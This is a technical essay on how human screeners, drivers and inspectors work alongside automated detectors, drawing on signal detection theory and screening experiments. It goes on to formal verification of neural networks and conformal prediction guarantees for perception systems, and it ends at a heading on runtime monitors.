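A screener's hit rate is the share of dangerous bags they reject, and their false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags they reject. Neither rate measures skill by itself, since someone who rejects every bag scores 100% on both. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones from the willingness to reject bags. It assumes that each image gives the screener some amount of evidence for a threat, and that this amount follows a bell curve for each type of bag. Dangerous bags give more evidence on average, but the two curves overlap. The screener rejects any bag whose evidence exceeds a personal cut-off, called the criterion, which works like a detector's confidence threshold.

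Researchers calculate sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c, from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function z turns a rate into a distance in standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(84%) is about 1, z(50%) is 0 and z(2.3%) is about −2. A screener who finds 84% of threats and rejects 16% of harmless bags has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If the same screener becomes reluctant to reject bags, and finds 50% of threats and rejects 2.3% of harmless bags, d′ is still 2 but c rises to 1.

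The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Threats vary a lot in how easy they are to see, so the curve for dangerous bags is probably wider. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) asked 31 screeners to inspect some bags as they would at work and to clear others only if they could recognize every object as harmless. Ten screeners hardly changed their behaviour. For the other 21, the hit rate on familiar threats rose from 79% to 90% and the false alarm rate from 9% to 25%. Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, as if the stricter instruction had made them less skilled.

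A different measure allows for the unequal widths:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\,[z(H) - s\,z(F)]$$

Here, s is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the dangerous one. With s set to 0.6, a value from earlier research, the screeners' score was 2.03 before the change and 2.08 after it, so their skill stayed about the same. Confidence ratings from another 122 screeners gave an average s of 0.54. Many experiments with automated aids report only d′, but an aid that makes people readier to reject bags can improve their detection without changing d′.

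### Rare targets

People also change their criterion when threats become rare. In the original experiment, published by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner in 2005, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered artificial images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites this fourfold rise as the standard example of the effect. Some of these misses happen because people get used to pressing the "no" key and press it by mistake. In later experiments, people caught many of their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

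Professional screeners show the effect too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners looked through five sets of bags. Threats were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners spotted threats better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over into the fifth.

Detection seems to depend on how often each kind of item appears, as well as how often threats appear overall. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A screener who is good at finding guns may therefore still miss an unusual weapon.

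The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several attempts by Wolfe's group, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find a larger share of the rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

A better detector could make this problem worse for the screener who checks its output. If the software marks 95% of threats, the threats it misses, which the screener most needs to find, are one-twentieth as common as threats overall.

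### Threats projected into real bags

Many airports try to counter the effect with threat image projection. The X-ray machine inserts a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and afterwards shows the screener whether they responded correctly. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and the airport gets a hit rate for each of them. Under EU rules, a screener whose rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before screening again.

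The hit rate is only meaningful if the projected threats look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 such images from 14 machines at one airport. The screeners judged that 24% contained a visible fault, such as a knife passing through the heel of a shoe or a gun floating at an odd angle, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Altogether, 34% had at least one of these problems. The rate was 65% for threats projected among loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into a packed bag.

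Screeners at this airport found 88% of projected threats. If they recognized all of the unrealistic third as fakes, their hit rate on the rest would be about 82%. The true gap between these figures is probably smaller, because a busy screener would notice fewer faults than the raters, who knew that every image contained a projected threat and had just had an hour's lesson on spotting them.

### Screeners with a machine's advice

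*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students who had never screened a bag. Half of each group had an aid that drew a red frame around a suspected gun or knife. Its advice was right 75% of the time. It raised an alarm on every bag that contained a weapon, but it sometimes framed the wrong object or flagged a harmless bag.

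The aid helped the students, whose d′ rose from 1.15 to 1.49. The screeners' d′ rose only from 2.29 to 2.33, and the researchers concluded that the aid had not improved the screeners' performance. But the screeners with the aid rejected bags more readily. Their average scores correspond to a hit rate of about 84% and a false alarm rate of 9%, compared with 76% and 6% without the aid. At s = 0.6, d_a is about 2.2 with the aid and 2.0 without. With only 15 screeners in each group, that difference may be due to chance, but the data do not rule out a modest benefit.

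The researchers also measured compliance, the share of the aid's alarms that people accepted. Screeners accepted 76% and students 58%, although the two groups' ratings of their trust in the aid did not differ significantly. Most of the alarms were correct, and a skilled screener who finds the knife unaided will agree with a correct alarm anyway, so the higher acceptance rate is not good evidence that screeners deferred more to the aid.

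People comply with alarms less often when the alarms are usually wrong, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with simulated explosives detectors of varying quality. When the detector raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags and only 3 alarms in 10 were right, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on hard-to-see explosives. *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task* suggests that screeners match probabilities, accepting alarms about as often as they expect them to be right. That is a poor strategy when missing a bomb does far more harm than searching a harmless bag. At a real checkpoint, where threats are so rare that perhaps 1 alarm in 53,000 is right, screeners who followed this strategy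 would ignore nearly all alarms.

In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) gave 100 screeners a harder task by building every bomb, gun and knife into a laptop or another electronic device. One group saw the devices on their own in trays, and another saw them inside packed bags. Both groups had an aid that marked 12 of the 16 bombs, with a false alarm rate of 9%. A third group saw the devices in trays and had no aid.

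With the devices in trays, screeners found more bombs with the aid than without it, but they dismissed 42% of its correct alarms and missed 60% of the bombs it had not marked. With the devices in bags, they dismissed 54% and missed 82%. These rates imply that they found about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags, whereas the aid alone had marked 75%. The researchers had placed the alarms by hand to give the aid that hit rate, so a real machine might mark different bombs. Even so, screeners did worst on the bombs that the aid missed, which are the ones a human check is meant to catch.

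Screeners detected bombs better in an experiment three years later. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners and analyzed the results of 99. The screeners searched images of passengers' bags into which bombs, guns and knives had been merged. The aid again marked 75% of the bombs, and the screeners found more than 90% of them, according to *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025), a newsletter from CASRA, which supplied the simulator. Trained screeners know what a bomb's wires and detonator look like, but a laptop's components tend to hide them.

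The aid in the 2025 experiment was designed to detect only explosives, but it sometimes drew a frame around a harmless object in a bag that had a knife elsewhere. Screeners missed more knives when this happened often. The effect was smaller for guns, which are larger and easier to recognize. The researchers recommend either telling screeners to look through the whole image after an alarm or sending every bag with an alarm straight to a search.

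### Who has the last word

The table applies the average rates from Huegli and colleagues' 2022 experiment to four ways an airport can divide the work between screener and software. Screeners in the experiment worked under the second arrangement. The figures for the third and fourth are calculated on the assumption that screeners would behave the same way under those arrangements.

| Arrangement | Bombs found (trays) | Harmless bags searched (trays) | Bombs found (packed bags) | Harmless bags searched (packed bags) |
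|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides alone | 75% | 9% | 75% | 9% |
| Screener sees every bag and can dismiss alarms | 54% | 9% | 39% | 3% |
| Screener sees only bags with alarms and can dismiss them | 44% | 1% | 35% | 1% |
| Staff search every bag with an alarm and the screener checks the rest | 85% | 17% | 80% | 12% |

Screeners contribute most in the last arrangement because they can add to the machine's alarms but cannot cancel them. This arrangement also leads to more searches. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, reached a similar conclusion from experiments at two airports. Detection was better when every bag with an alarm was searched than when screeners could dismiss alarms, but there were slightly more false alarms.

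Some manufacturers now offer systems that show screeners only the bags with alarms. This arrangement has the worst result in the table. The calculation may underestimate its performance, since people who see only suspicious bags might take the alarms more seriously. But if the software looks only for explosives, every gun and knife in the bags it clears will get through.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested screening software with 18 students at a simulated subway checkpoint. The software's advice was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and in one condition it hid the bags it judged safe. Students in the 70% group called hiding bags unacceptable because the software would let through 30% of forbidden items. Those in the 90% group rated it higher than both kinds of alarm that left every bag visible, even though 10% of forbidden items would still get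 through.

Zhou also measured how much the students improved on the software when they saw every bag with a simple "danger" or "safe" message. Their d′ was about 70% higher than the software's when the software was right 70% of the time, but only 11% higher when it was right 90% of the time. When the message had four grades of certainty, the students did worse than the software at its highest accuracy level, with a d′ of 1.87 against 2.56. Each level had only six students, and Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the software, which biases the comparison in favour of people.

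*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* made a larger comparison, using recorded decisions on 33,819 security images that an expert then judged again. The inspectors rejected 90% of the bags they should have rejected and 5% of the harmless ones, while the software rejected 96% and 20%. Stopping every bag rejected by either would have caught all the bags that should have been rejected, with about 23% false alarms.

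That perfect score is implausible. The inspectors missed 840 items and the software missed 339, yet the results include no item that both missed. They would share about 38 misses if their misses were independent, and more if the same items are hard for both. Most likely, the expert seldom overturned a decision on which the inspector and the software had agreed, so both probably performed worse than their scores show.

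### Inspectors and a network on the same welds

For industrial parts, researchers have mostly compared people with the software instead of pairing them. Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, scanned a stainless-steel pipe weld that contained three fatigue cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. They extracted the cracks' ultrasonic signals, weakened some to imitate smaller cracks, and inserted them at new positions in the scan. This gave them 20,000 images to train a network. They showed the network and three experienced inspectors 200 new images, 86 of which contained a crack.

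The network found all 86 cracks, down to 0.9 mm, and raised no false alarms. The three inspectors reached 90% detection only at crack sizes of 3.0, 2.7 and 5.6 mm, and raised 36, 917 and 2 false alarms respectively.

The test favoured the network, whose performance Virkkunen and colleagues call superhuman. The network only had to classify each image as containing a crack or not, so it could raise at most 114 false alarms. The inspectors had to mark where the cracks were and could mark any number of places. More importantly, all the test images came from the same three cracks as the training images. One American standard for such trials specifies 30 different cracks, and the researchers do not expect this network to work on cracks in general.

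The differences among the three inspectors deserve as much attention as the network's score, because the reliability of "a human check" in a safety case would depend heavily on which of them did it. Virkkunen and colleagues also report that the inspectors and the network had difficulty with the same crack. If such overlap is common, an inspector who checks the network's work will catch fewer of its misses than their separate miss rates would suggest.

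### Drivers who have to take over

Screeners in the 2022 and 2025 experiments had up to 15 seconds for each bag, far longer than a driver usually has. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long people take to take back control of an automated car. The average was about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 75 metres. Averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had practised and when the warning was a sound or a vibration. They responded more slowly when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road.

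Drivers take longer to resume control from automation when nothing forces them to hurry. In a simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take back control at 70 mph (113 km/h) with no hazard ahead, which took them between 2 and 26 seconds. A designer who plans for the average time would leave the slowest drivers without enough.

In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before an obstacle. Drivers given the shorter warning responded faster, but their manoeuvres were generally worse. Studies that measure takeover time should therefore also measure what the driver does next, such as how hard they brake or whether they check the neighbouring lane.

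All of these times are measured from a warning. If perception software misses a pedestrian, it gives no warning, and crash investigators have found cases in which an alert came too late to help. Trent Victor and colleagues studied failures without a warning on a test track in 2018. After about half an hour of reliable automated driving, the car failed to react to an object in its lane. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking straight at it. The researchers had told the drivers that the system had limits and that they were responsible for supervising it. Many of those who crashed had apparently expected the car to deal with the object.

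Drivers, like screeners, are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which people were less likely to notice road hazards when these were rare. A driver who has to intervene only once a month gets very little practice at noticing when to do so.

### When two do better than one

Screeners found more bombs than the software when they could recognize the bombs themselves, but fewer when the bombs were hidden in electronics and they could not judge whether an alarm was right. People therefore help most with targets they can already find well. This is a problem for safety because developers usually want a human check for hard cases. People can still help in those cases if they are not allowed to dismiss alarms, but only by adding the few targets they find on their own.

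The students in Zhou's study improved a poor detector's results a great deal but a good one's only a little. As detectors improve, the same amount of human error also undoes a larger share of what they achieve, so an airport that buys a better detector should test again whether letting screeners dismiss its alarms still helps.

Laboratory conditions probably make screeners perform better than they would at a checkpoint. Between 12% and 50% of the images in the screener experiments from 2019, 2022 and 2025 contained a threat. At an airport, only about 2–4% do, even counting projected threats and covert tests, and real threats are far rarer. The experimental sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and in 2022 and 2025 the researchers told screeners how often the aid would be wrong. Screeners at work learn this slowly, if at all, and with passengers waiting.

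Other differences may have the opposite effect. A volunteer who misses a simulated bomb puts nobody in danger, while the fear of missing a real one might make screeners more careful. An airport could find out by projecting images of threats into scans of real bags, some with the software's red frame and some without, and comparing the hit rates. This would measure how well working screeners and the software detect threats together at the normal pace of the job.

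## Mathematical guarantees: verified networks and conformal prediction

Benchmarks, track trials and experiments with screeners examine only a sample of cases, so they may miss a dangerous one. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output meets a specified condition for every input in a defined set, including untested ones. It works best for small networks and simple sets. Conformal prediction works with detectors of any size, but its guarantee holds only on average, at a chosen rate.

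### A proof for a two-pixel image

Imagine a camera with only two pixels, whose brightness values x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. A tiny network calculates a score for "pedestrian" from them:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 0.5\,x_2$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The two-pixel image (0.8, 0.2) has a score of 0.7. The developer wants to prove that the score stays above 0.5 when noise changes each pixel by up to 0.1. Testing cannot prove this because there are infinitely many possible noisy images.

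The simplest method calculates the range of each part of the formula. Here x₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference x₁ − x₂ is therefore at least 0.4 and the term 0.5x₂ is at least 0.05, so the score is at least 0.45. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the requirement.

The bound is weak because it uses x₂ = 0.3 in the first term and x₂ = 0.1 in the second, although x₂ is the same pixel in both terms. A better method tracks how the terms are related. The difference is always positive in this set, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the score is x₁ − 0.5x₂. Its lowest value is 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, which completes the proof. Verification programs carry ranges or linear expressions like these through a network layer by layer, a process called bound propagation.

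It becomes harder when a ReLU may or may not output zero. Let each pixel change by up to 0.4, so that x₁ lies between 0.4 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.6. The difference can now be negative. ReLU never outputs less than its input, so the score is still at least x₁ − 0.5x₂, but this expression can fall to 0.1. If the developer needs a score above 0.15, the bound leaves the question open. A program can then split the problem in two:

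- If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the score is x₁ − 0.5x₂. Because x₂ is no larger than x₁, this is at least 0.5x₁, and so at least 0.2.
- If x₁ is smaller than x₂, ReLU outputs zero and the score is 0.5x₂. This is more than 0.5x₁, and so more than 0.2.

Both cases pass, so the requirement holds for the whole set. This method is called branch and bound. A network with 1,000 undecided ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases, too many to check one by one, so the program splits only the cases its bounds cannot settle. It also searches for a counterexample, an input in the set that breaks the requirement. It stops when it has a proof or a counterexample, or when it runs out of time.

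Tighter bounds reduce the splitting needed. In the example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is also at least half of x₁ − x₂. With this lower bound, the score is at least 0.5x₁, and therefore at least 0.2, without any split. The leading programs automatically search for good slopes, like the one-half used here.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen entries. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven. The program α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, won both times.

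Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The rules allow six hours for each set of problems, or 20 seconds per problem in one set and 480 in another. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The percentage depends heavily on the choice of problems. Nearly a third of them concern sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 weights, and α,β-CROWN settled all of these. Competing teams also vote on which sets of problems count in the main track. A developer therefore cannot read the 94% as the chance of verifying a network of their own.

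Four sets come closer to the vision systems in cars and scanners. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Image size in pixels | Permitted change | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 | Small changes to pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9–1.8 million weights | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | Changes to all pixels, at five strengths | 0 | 36 | 9 |
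| Indoor-object classifiers, 0.5–7.4 million weights | 32 × 56 | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGGNet-16 photograph classifier, 138 million weights | 224 × 224 | Changes to anything from one pixel to all | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The YOLO result is the most relevant because the network draws boxes. The verified version replaces most of the original YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network to make verification feasible. Shrinking a 1920 × 1080 camera frame to 52 × 52 pixels would reduce a pedestrian 100 pixels tall to about 5 pixels. The proved property is that at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence. It applies to the network's raw output, so the later step that removes overlapping boxes could still delete that box.

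No verification program proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, although one of them recognizes 96% of German signs in ordinary tests. These networks use only +1 and −1 as weights to save power, which may make them unusually fragile. But a car maker that checked only the accuracy figure would not have known about the 36 counterexamples.

VGGNet-16 shows that large networks can sometimes be verified. However, its benchmark set has only 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each, and some of them change only a single pixel.

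Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes on ordinary images. The competition included networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. One of them classified 84% of the photographs correctly, compared with well over 90% for ordinary networks. For 66% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A wider network classified 85% correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove this for only 60%, partly because twice as many checks ran out of time. Networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 classified about 57% correctly, and proofs at that level succeeded for about 35%.

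### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A proof about real numbers may not hold exactly on a computer, because computers round the result of nearly every calculation. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different scores. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that broke the requirement or came within a small tolerance of breaking it.

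That rule allowed contradictory answers to count as correct. Suppose a score must stay above 0.5 and its true minimum is 0.50003. One program can prove that the requirement holds, while another, allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, can submit the image that scores 0.50003 as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues point out that the tolerance had in effect changed the problem.

In 2026 the organizers required the counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted set, then ran the network on that input with one fixed version of the software. If the output broke the requirement only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the program still earned full points, but its answer could not be used to mark another program's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the fixed software also rounds its results.

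A car maker has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Engineers often convert a network to lower-precision numbers so that it runs faster on the vehicle's chip. The converted network computes a different function, so a proof about the original does not automatically apply to it.

Verifiers can have bugs too. The competition's organizers penalized NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN for one. They recorded none for Vibecheck, which came second and whose developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool. A developer who relies on a verifier in a safety case needs evidence that the verifier is correct. In the long term, the organizers aim to make every verifier output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

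### No definition of a pedestrian

Verification requires a written description of the inputs, and nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. The pedestrian might be a child in a costume, a man half hidden by a van or a woman pushing a bicycle.

Most image problems in the competition therefore start from one labelled image and allow small changes to it. Proofs for 10,000 images cover only those images and small changes to them, so they will not cover what the car's camera records on the next street.

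In the two-pixel example, changes of up to 0.1 cover 4% of all possible images. With ten pixels, the same tolerance covers about one ten-millionth of them. These figures overstate the problem, because almost every combination of pixel values is noise that no camera would record. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) describes natural images as a thin, complicated surface within the space of all combinations. But nobody has a formula for that surface, so a verifier cannot use it as its set of inputs.

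Proofs of stability are also useful only for images that the network classifies correctly, because a network that never reports a pedestrian is perfectly stable. People therefore have to label the images first, so that the network's classifications can be checked.

### Proofs about a change of viewpoint

One reply to this objection is to verify the network against a single kind of change that engineers can describe exactly, such as a camera bracket bending by a degree, rather than try to describe every pedestrian. Letting every pixel vary independently represents this change poorly. A set large enough to contain the rotated image also contains vast numbers of images that no rotation could produce, and the proof may fail because of one of those.

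Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, describe the camera's movement directly. When a camera views a flat surface such as a traffic sign from a new position, a formula called a homography gives each point's new position in the image. The brightness of each pixel then depends only on how the camera has moved. As the camera turns, a pixel might change from black (the background) to white (the sign) and then to grey.

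The verifier needs straight lines, so the method fits a few lines below and above this curve, using sample angles. A line that should lie below the curve might still rise above it between two samples. Suppose that it overshoots the curve by f₁ at one sample and f₂ at the next, that the samples are h degrees apart, and that the overshoot cannot change faster than L per degree. Between the samples, it can then be no more than

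$$\frac{f_1 + f_2}{2} + \frac{L\,h}{2}$$

If the line touches the curve at both samples, with L = 0.2 and h = 0.1, the overshoot is at most 0.01. The program adds samples until this limit is precise enough, then lowers the line by that amount. The lowered line is a proven bound, which the program passes to a verifier.

Durand and colleagues tested networks from earlier competitions on 100 images each of handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs. For sideways camera turns of up to 5 degrees, they proved that the answer stayed correct for 25% of the digits and 7% of the objects. The proven share of digits was 76% for turns of up to 1 degree and zero for turns of up to 10 degrees. They could not prove that the answer stayed correct for any traffic sign under any of six kinds of camera movement. Some of the traffic-sign checks ran out of time, so a few of those signs might be safe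 despite the lack of proof.

The competition's own camera-movement problems are much easier. They allow movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of around 0.00025 degrees, far smaller than the vibration of a moving vehicle.

The researchers also tested a network that tells pilots whether the runway is visible during an approach. They could verify the network on 16% of images for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres, and on 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree. Its developers had not trained it to withstand such changes, so these figures reflect current practice and may not be the best achievable.

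The formula for a moving camera assumes a flat scene. This holds for a road marking but not for a pedestrian, because moving the camera sideways reveals background that the person had hidden. Turning the camera on the spot reveals nothing behind the person, so the formula for rotation holds for any scene. But turning does bring new areas into view at the edges of the image, and these have to be filled in. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees, the researchers obtained proofs for 34% of everyday objects when they filled the edges with black and 42% when they used a mirror image of the picture.

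A second network can also define the set of images. One set of problems at VNN-COMP 2026 uses a network that generates images of the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. Another network estimates the distance from the generated image, and the verifier must prove that the estimate is close enough. α,β-CROWN found 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples in 21 problems. These proofs cover many more realistic changes than proofs about pixel noise do, but they don't cover real vehicles that the generator would never produce.

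### Verifying the whole braking system

Another approach is to model how often perception fails, rather than analyse individual images. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* for a car with automatic braking that approaches a stationary car. The system brakes only while its detector, a version of YOLO11, reports the obstacle. The researchers wanted upper and lower limits on the chance that the moving car would stop in time.

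The method first divides the distance to the obstacle into bins, perhaps 5 metres wide, and counts how often the detector succeeds in each. It then calculates a confidence interval for each bin. If the whole analysis has to hold with 95% confidence and there are 40 bins, each interval needs a confidence of 99.875%, because the 40 intervals share the permitted 5% chance of error. For a bin with 900 detections in 1,000 images, the interval runs from about 87% to 93%.

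That interval describes the average over the bin, but detection is usually better at the near end than the far end. The researchers therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much it changes across the bin and widen the interval by that amount at both ends. If the curve changes by 4 percentage points, the interval becomes about 83% to 97%.

The last step combines these ranges with a model of the car's speed, position and brakes. A program called a model checker then calculates the lowest and highest chance of avoiding a crash for any detection probabilities within the ranges. The perception model is called conservative because its ranges are meant to be wide enough to contain the detector's true probabilities.

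Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 detection results in the driving simulator CARLA. They also ran the full braking system 500 times, starting from 50 metres away at 72 km/h, and it crashed 330 times. Their calculated range for the crash rate contained the observed rate at every bin width they tried, while the range from an earlier method, which used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals, never did.

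The guarantee depends on the fitted curve capturing how much detection varies within a bin. The model also bases the chance of detection only on distance, so a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely, although real misses tend to persist. This persistence also affects the confidence intervals, because the 181,000 results came from only 500 approaches, and the roughly 4,300 results in a 5-metre bin could be worth as few as 500 independent ones.

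The obstacle was always a red Toyota Prius. To make the same claim about pedestrians, a developer would need data from approaches to many different people in many conditions. The method does not require a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, but like any statistical test, it needs a representative sample of pedestrians.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction treats the detector as a black box and adds a safety margin to its output. Developers usually use a version called split conformal prediction, which needs labelled images that played no part in training. Suppose that an inspection network estimates the depth of cracks, and that the developer wants an upper limit that is too low for no more than 1% of cracks, so α = 0.01. The developer then does the following:

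1. Run the finished network on n cracks of known depth, the calibration examples. Here n = 999.
2. For each crack, record a score that measures the error, in this case the true depth minus the estimate.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the developer takes the 990th smallest score.
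5. Add that score to every new estimate. If it is 0.4 mm and the network estimates a depth of 2.0 mm, the upper limit is 2.4 mm.

The proof assumes that the new crack comes from the same source as the 999 calibration cracks. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the limit is high enough. The proof does not depend on how the network works or on the shape of the error distribution, so the guarantee holds even for a poor network, although the margin will be large.

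A stricter target requires more examples. With α = 0.01, the developer needs at least 99 calibration cracks, because with fewer the formula points to a position past the end of the list of scores. A target of one error in a million requires at least 999,999. Conformal prediction therefore still requires many tests when failures must be rare.

### Boxes around railway signals

*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to an object detector. Some of the researchers work for SNCF, the French national railway, which is interested in software that helps drivers read signals on lines without in-cab displays. Their 1,395 images came from videos of 25 French lines. The team used 700 images for calibration and 395 for the final test.

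The researchers wanted the box to contain the whole signal at least 90% of the time. They divided the permitted 10% error equally among the box's four sides, so each side's margin had to be large enough 97.5% of the time. They tried margins of a fixed number of pixels and margins proportional to the box's size.

Before the correction, 10.6% of the detected signals lay entirely inside their boxes. The share rose to 92.1% with fixed margins and 89.4% with proportional margins. The 90% guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so a single result can fall slightly below it, as the one for proportional margins did.

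The proportional margins added 22% of the box's width on the left, 21% on the right, 37% of its height at the top and 21% at the bottom. This multiplied the area by 1.43 × 1.58, or about 2.26. That may be acceptable if another program examines the box to read the signal. But a car's planning software might brake for an enlarged box around a pedestrian who is safely on the pavement.

The guarantee applies only to signals the detector found, because widening boxes does not recover signals the detector missed. If a detector finds 80% of signals and 90% of its boxes contain the whole signal, only 72% of all signals are fully inside a box.

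Conformal risk control, a later extension, can limit misses. Instead of counting each prediction as right or wrong, it can use any measure of loss that has an upper limit and falls as the prediction set grows. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) explains the method and uses it to guarantee the share of a signal's pixels that the boxes cover, which is less strict than requiring the boxes to contain the whole signal.

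For misses, the loss could be the share of targets in an image that the detector fails to report, and the developer would lower the confidence threshold until this loss was small enough. If R is the average loss on n calibration images and no image can have a loss above 1, the condition is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,R + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 images and α = 0.01, the detector may miss at most 0.9% of targets on average in the calibration images. Sometimes no threshold achieves this, because the detector draws no box at all around some targets. When one does, the lower threshold will usually cause more false alarms, which the guarantee does not limit.

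### When the average misleads

A detector can meet a 99% guarantee overall and still do much worse on one group of images. Suppose 90% of its images are taken by day and 10% at night, and its boxes contain the whole object 99.9% of the time by day and 90.9% at night. The overall rate is 99%, but about one in 11 boxes at night misses part of the object. Developers can calibrate day and night separately, but they then need labelled examples for each group and have to know beforehand which groups matter.

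The 99% is also an average over possible sets of calibration examples. A developer might happen to collect 999 easy cracks and calculate a margin that is too small. With 999 independent examples and a target of 1%, the true error rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. A developer who has to show with high confidence that the rate is below 1% therefore needs a larger margin than the standard method gives.

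The proof requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing them. Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable, because each closely resembles the one before. The railway researchers left at least 3 seconds between extracted frames in their first study and 5 seconds in the second. But a working train receives a continuous stream of images, and they acknowledge that adapting the guarantee to such streams is an unsolved theoretical problem.

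Distribution shift breaks the same condition. For example, a developer might set the margin on one side of a box so that 1% of errors exceed it in clear weather. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and fog doubles their spread, about 12% will exceed the margin. Nothing in the method's output will show that the guarantee has failed. A new baggage scanner could have the same effect, given how much accuracy detectors lose on unfamiliar machines.

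A formal proof remains true after such a change, but it does not cover the new images. If a developer has proved that a network's answer for a particular image stays the same under any rotation of up to 1 degree, the proof does not apply to another image taken in fog. Conformal calibration is easier to renew, since the airport can label images from the new scanner and recalculate the margin in minutes. Collecting those images takes longer, and until the airport has them, it does not know how large the margin should be.

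## Runtime monitors: experiments on detecting perception failures in operation

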